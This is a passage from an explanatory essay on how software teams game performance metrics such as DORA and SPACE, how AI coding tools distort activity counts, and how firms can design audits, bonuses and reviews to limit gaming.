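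A firm can also weaken the incentive to game a sales target without cutting total pay. If the hundredth sale earns a $5,000 bonus, a salesperson with 99 sales gains $5,000 by getting one more, even dishonestly. Paying $50 for each sale instead costs the firm the same at 100 sales, but the last sale then earns only $50. The salesperson still gains nothing from work that the sales count leaves out, so they still have a reason to shift effort away from it. A weak reward can also fail to prevent gaming because people care about more than pay, as Amazon's unofficial leaderboard showed.

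Using a measure only for information removes the official reward. Austin objected that employees rarely believe a promise to use it only that way, so the employer has to make the promise hard to break. Microsoft tries to do this with a system that covers tens of thousands of its developers. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) explains that leaders see figures for groups of 50 or more engineers, team managers see figures for groups of five or more, and nobody gets a dashboard of individuals. Shopify made a smaller change, according to *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026). It replaced its AI leaderboard with a usage dashboard and added automatic cut-offs for runaway AI agents.

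Neither account compares the new arrangement with the old, so they show that large firms can work this way but not how much gaming it prevents. The protection is also incomplete. In a team of five, a manager who knows what four people did can work out what the fifth did. A company that stores individual records can open them when it needs to choose whom to lay off. And if a figure has no consequences, a team may watch its work slow down for a year and do nothing.

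### The DORA measures and how they check one another

Using several measures helps counter effort shifting, because neglect of one part of the work should show up in another measure. The best-known set in software comes from DORA, a research programme that has surveyed software teams since 2014 and is now part of Google. The set began with four measures of how a team delivers changes to users. In 2024 DORA added deployment rework rate, where a deployment is the release of a change into live use.

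The definitions below follow *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics* (Harvey). The ways to game the metrics are inferred from those definitions, not from records of what teams have done.

| Measure | Definition | A way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Change lead time | Time from saving a change in the shared code records to releasing it | Save the change only when the work is nearly finished |
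| Deployment frequency | Number of releases in a period | Release trivial changes one by one |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to recover from a release that needs immediate repair | Declare the service restored while some users still can't reach it |
| Change fail rate | Share of releases that need immediate repair | Call the failure a minor fault and fix it next week |
| Deployment rework rate | Share of releases that are unplanned repairs after an incident | Put the repair inside the next planned release |

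DORA's founders wanted to stop one department from doing well at another's expense. Engineering Enablement's *How to Misuse & Abuse DORA Metrics* quotes them explaining that they chose results that different functions must work together to improve. If developers answered only for speed and operations staff only for stability, each group could meet its goal by making the other's job harder.

Combining these measures protects against gaming less well than it appears to, because one trick can improve several at once. In an example from CD Foundation, three of a team's ten deployments are unplanned, a rework rate of 30 per cent. Suppose two of the ten also failed, a fail rate of 20 per cent, and the team then releases ten harmless corrections to the wording on its website. Its deployment frequency doubles, its rework rate falls to 15 per cent and its fail rate falls to 10 per cent. Users have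 had just as many failures as before, which a manager would notice by looking at the number of failures as well as the rate.

Small releases are often a real improvement, and Harvey recommends them because they are easier to understand and repair. But teams can game a count of releases by adding ones that nobody needs. The measures also miss faults too minor to count as a "failure". Barking Iguana's *Two Deploys to Ship One Feature*, a programmer's blog post, describes teams that release half-finished features and quietly complete them in a second release, while all four of the original measures look excellent.

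DORA's researchers say the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth. In DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), the two groups of teams that did well on both made up nearly 40 per cent of the sample. But a well-run team may be fast and stable for the same reasons, such as good automated tests, so the finding doesn't show that a badly run team ordered to double its speed could do so without breaking more. DORA advises against turning the measures into goals, and recommends comparing a service with its own past instead of with other teams.

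### SPACE and the trouble with adding measures

SPACE, a framework that six researchers published in 2021, covers developers' work more broadly. Its name stands for satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. Performance means results, such as reliable software, while activity means counts, such as the number of pull requests. A firm using SPACE should choose measures from at least three of the five areas, and at least one measure should come from asking people about their experience.

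SPACE was a response to managers who judged developers by activity alone. At Microsoft, in the first two months of compulsory remote work in 2020, pull requests per developer rose by more than 20 per cent, while 78 per cent of developers reported feeling burned out. A manager who saw only the pull requests would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

Each area of SPACE can still be gamed. Developers can split pull requests, approve colleagues' code with a friendly comment without really reading it, or block out their calendars to create "uninterrupted" time. If a team's survey score affects its budget, its members have reason to report that they are happy. A manager who is free to choose three areas can pick the three that look best. Engineering Enablement's *Five years later*, one co-author's account of a reunion of all six, mentions firms that bundle measures so that anyone who raises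 one must answer for the others. Bundling makes selective reporting harder if someone else chooses the bundle.

The measures in a bundle must also be independent. In late 2025, a Microsoft division of several thousand developers set a target of at least 25 hours a week of uninterrupted time for the fifth of developers who had the least. Within eight weeks, uninterrupted time rose by 2.1 hours per developer, twice as much as in a control group. "Bad developer days", a composite measure of frustrations at work, fell by 25 per cent. The two measures overlap, because a shortage of uninterrupted time is one of the things that make a day count as bad. Houck and colleagues attribute half of the fall to the extra uninterrupted time, so only the other half is evidence of a wider benefit.

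### Moving closer to the outcome

The closer a measure is to the outcome, the harder it is to improve the number without achieving anything. Microsoft's main measure of speed is the time from the first planning of an idea to the day customers can use it. This measure would have shown the long delays outside development at one of the organisations in Norton's talk. Teams can still game it by waiting to write an idea down or by choosing smaller ideas. It also doesn't show whether customers wanted the feature.

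Houck and colleagues recommend measures that do good even when people game them. Their example is the time a new employee takes to complete a first pull request. One organisation of about 4,000 developers deliberately gave new hires a trivial first task, which improved the figure by 30 per cent. Those new hires completed 23 per cent more pull requests than a control group over the next twelve months. Interviews suggested that the trivial task helped because even correcting a typing error requires a newcomer to set up a computer, find the right code and learn how colleagues review it.

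The evidence for this attractive idea is thin. The number of pull requests is an activity count, and the same paper warns against treating such counts as outcomes. The benefit also depended on how the organisation gamed the measure. If a manager had set up everything in advance and told the newcomer which button to press, the time would have fallen even further, but the newcomer would have learned little.

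Outcomes still arrive late and depend partly on luck, so paying people by them has costs too.

### How AI-written code makes the numbers noisier

AI tools have made activity counts less useful as a measure by making activity easier to produce. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed a practitioner whose organisation had gone from about four million lines of AI-generated code a year to a projected fifteen million a month, 45 times the earlier rate. The practitioner could not put a value on the extra code, and thought the figure should be treated as a warning but not used to manage anyone's performance.

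Houck and colleagues argue that AI changes the meaning of a pull request but leaves outcome measures stable. One of their own main measures is a problem for this argument because it counts pull requests. They judge quality partly by the number of pull requests a team completes per incident, and a higher number is better. A team with 200 pull requests and 10 incidents scores 20. If AI tools help it produce 400 pull requests and 15 incidents, it scores about 27. The score improves even though users suffer 50% more incidents. The extra incidents may be acceptable if the extra changes are valuable, but AI has made that harder to assume.

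Surveys don't settle how well a tool works, because the result can depend on which question is asked. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from nearly 3,000 developers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Eighty-six per cent were satisfied with it, yet around 60 per cent said it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and time saved was only 0.34, so either answer accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in the other. Over 100 developers who reported saving two hours or more were neutral or dissatisfied.

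A firm that asked only about satisfaction would therefore call the tool a success, while one that asked only about time might cancel it. In 11 further interviews, developers cared about whether they were still learning, felt the code was their own and could solve problems without help. Chen and colleagues found none of these concerns in DORA or SPACE. Ownership matters in practice because someone who wrote the code knows where to look when it breaks.

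Self-reported time savings can also change quickly. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that, in a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68 to 26 per cent in a year. The tools are unlikely to have become that much worse, so the respondents or their expectations probably changed.

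DORA's delivery measures resist gaming better, though they have become harder to interpret. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability. A year earlier, according to RedMonk (2025), AI was linked to lower throughput. Lead time is counted only from when a developer commits a change, so it misses time saved in writing the code but includes any added wait for a reviewer.

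Conaway, writing for DORA, rejects ranking developers by token use because the rankings are easy to game, and calls individual scores harmful. Conaway cites reports of developers keeping their best prompts from colleagues to stay ahead. Conaway grants that rankings may get hesitant staff to try the tools, but thinks teams can judge AI by the outcome measures they already have. This advice is sound for tokens but less convincing for releases, because AI can produce small, harmless changes that make a team look better on three of DORA's five measures.

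### Surprise checks, audits and revised targets

People can't aim at a measure they don't know about, so some teams that develop AI agents test them on private sets of tasks, which they change regularly. One practitioner told Lyu and colleagues that public tests stopped being a useful reference within about three months because developers had deliberately tuned their agents to pass them. But people, unlike programs, resent secret tests. Secrecy can also distort their behaviour, as it did among the ride-hailing drivers who feared for their ratings.

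A firm can get some of the benefit without the secrecy by publishing ten things it cares about and checking two at random each month. Staff then know the rules but can't safely neglect any of the ten. However, the firm can no longer follow every figure from month to month.

Auditing a sample works against falsification, and also against gaming if the auditor looks at the work itself. If 20 of a team's 200 pull requests are padding, an auditor who reads ten at random has about a 66 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. Chicago's retests show how much a good check can reveal. To catch padding, though, the auditor has to ask whether anyone would miss the change if it were removed, and must have no stake in the answer.

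Finally, an employer can revise a target after watching how people respond. Kaplan-Moss, a software developer, recommends tracking DORA's measures for several quarters before setting any targets, or never setting them. DORA has revised the measures themselves, as Harvey (2026) recounts in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*. In 2023 it narrowed recovery time to failures caused by a software change, because the old definition also counted events such as a power cut at a data centre. It added the rework rate after its researchers realised that change fail rate was partly a proxy for rework.

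Revising a measure catches gaming that nobody foresaw, but it breaks comparisons with earlier years. People may also learn to hold back for fear of a higher target, as Soviet factory directors did. An employer can reduce this fear by fixing the review date in advance and promising to change a target because it produced padding, but not because people beat it.

### Managers' case for numbers, and the case for trust

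Most of these remedies ultimately rely on someone's judgement, which managers have good reasons to distrust. It can favour whoever is friendly, talks well in meetings or sits nearby. Managers' own interests can also affect their decisions, as when the sales managers kept weak sellers to meet a quota. Averaging several people's judgements reduces their independent errors but not the biases they share. If four reviewers each make an independent error of about one point, their average is off by about half a point, but if all four share a one-point bias, the average has the same bias.

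Unmeasured work can also be neglected. Critics blame the new-patient target at the English hospital where people lost their sight, but a manager could reply that someone should also have counted the delayed follow-up appointments. Without numbers, the hospital might not have noticed either problem.

Measurement is also needed for accountability. A board or a taxpayer can't inspect the work and needs some evidence that the money achieved something. An employee who thinks a rating is unfair needs evidence too. *The Intended Uses of Performance Measurement in Organizations*, InformIT's extract from Austin's book, accepts that worries about one member of a group taking advantage of the rest are "common and legitimate". *How to empower software delivery teams as a business leader*, by Fenton, Kropf and Lumma, adds that a team without measures learns little from its experiments and may make things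 worse without knowing.

The case for trust is that much of the best work is hard to count. A practitioner interviewed by Lyu and colleagues said that exceptional senior developers stand out largely for their taste, a sense of where to make a change and what a good solution looks like. Experienced colleagues recognise this taste, though nobody can measure it reliably. Professional norms can also protect quality when no one is watching, as with the programmer who refused to let it drop however large the bonus. Close monitoring may weaken such norms, and it did not improve performance on average across the studies that Siegel and colleagues combined. When the creators of SPACE discussed what they would now emphasise, trust was their most consistent answer.

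Relying on trust can fail too. A profession's standards may serve its members better than its customers, as when programmers rewrite working code because they find it ugly. Trust is also harder between strangers, such as a new manager and the 200 people they manage.

Managers have a stronger case for collecting numbers than for paying people by them. A board can see that a service fails twice as often as last year without knowing each programmer's count. Managers' judgement can also be checked and corrected using numbers. If a manager rates remote staff lower than others, but records and colleagues' accounts show no difference in their work, the manager should have to explain why. When results take a long time to appear and tasks compete for the same hours, pay should be based on informed judgement, with numbers used to challenge it.

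### A choice for one software team

The team that builds the hospital booking system has eight developers, and its managers want better evidence of how it is doing. What they want for patients is the right appointment without a struggle. They could divide the numbers like this:

| Numbers | Who sees them | Reward | What the choice gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity, and each developer's pull requests and token use | The team only | None | Managers may be slow to notice a developer who is struggling |
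| DORA's five measures, the number of incidents, the total AI bill and an anonymous survey | The team and its managers, every quarter | None | Managers can't rank this team against others |
| Share of patients seeking an appointment who book the right one online | Everyone | A small bonus, shared equally | No developer has a strong personal incentive |

The team keeps its velocity figures to itself because velocity is useful for planning but loses its meaning once managers ask for more of it. The team also keeps its token use figures to itself, but managers see the total bill because they have to pay it.

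The managers shouldn't cut the bonus after a serious incident, although they will be tempted to. Cutting it would give developers a reason not to report incidents, and the figure is most useful when people report freely. The hospital therefore gives up an obvious penalty for carelessness, so a colleague or manager who has looked at what happened should speak to anyone who was careless.

The bonus is tied to patients' bookings because these are closest to what the hospital wants. It should rise evenly with the share, so that no single booking matters much. If the team earned $8,000 for an improvement, each developer would get $1,000, even if one of them had done all the work. Splitting the bonus equally weakens each developer's incentives to help patients and to cheat by the same amount.

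If the hospital counted only people who started an online booking, the team could still game the share by steering patients with complicated needs away from the website. The hospital should therefore include patients who phoned or came to the desk, and a receptionist should call 30 of them at random each month to ask what happened. The calls take a day or so of the receptionist's time. They won't show whether the share changed because of the team's work or because the number of available doctors changed, so for the first two quarters the hospital should watch the figure without paying a bonus on it. The hospital loses any improvement the bonus might have brought in those six months.

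Individual raises and promotions would depend on the judgement of the team's manager and two experienced developers from elsewhere in the hospital, who read samples of the work and give written reasons. The developer can respond and present any of the team's internal figures that support their case. This takes far longer than ranking developers in a spreadsheet, and two careful panels may disagree about the same person.
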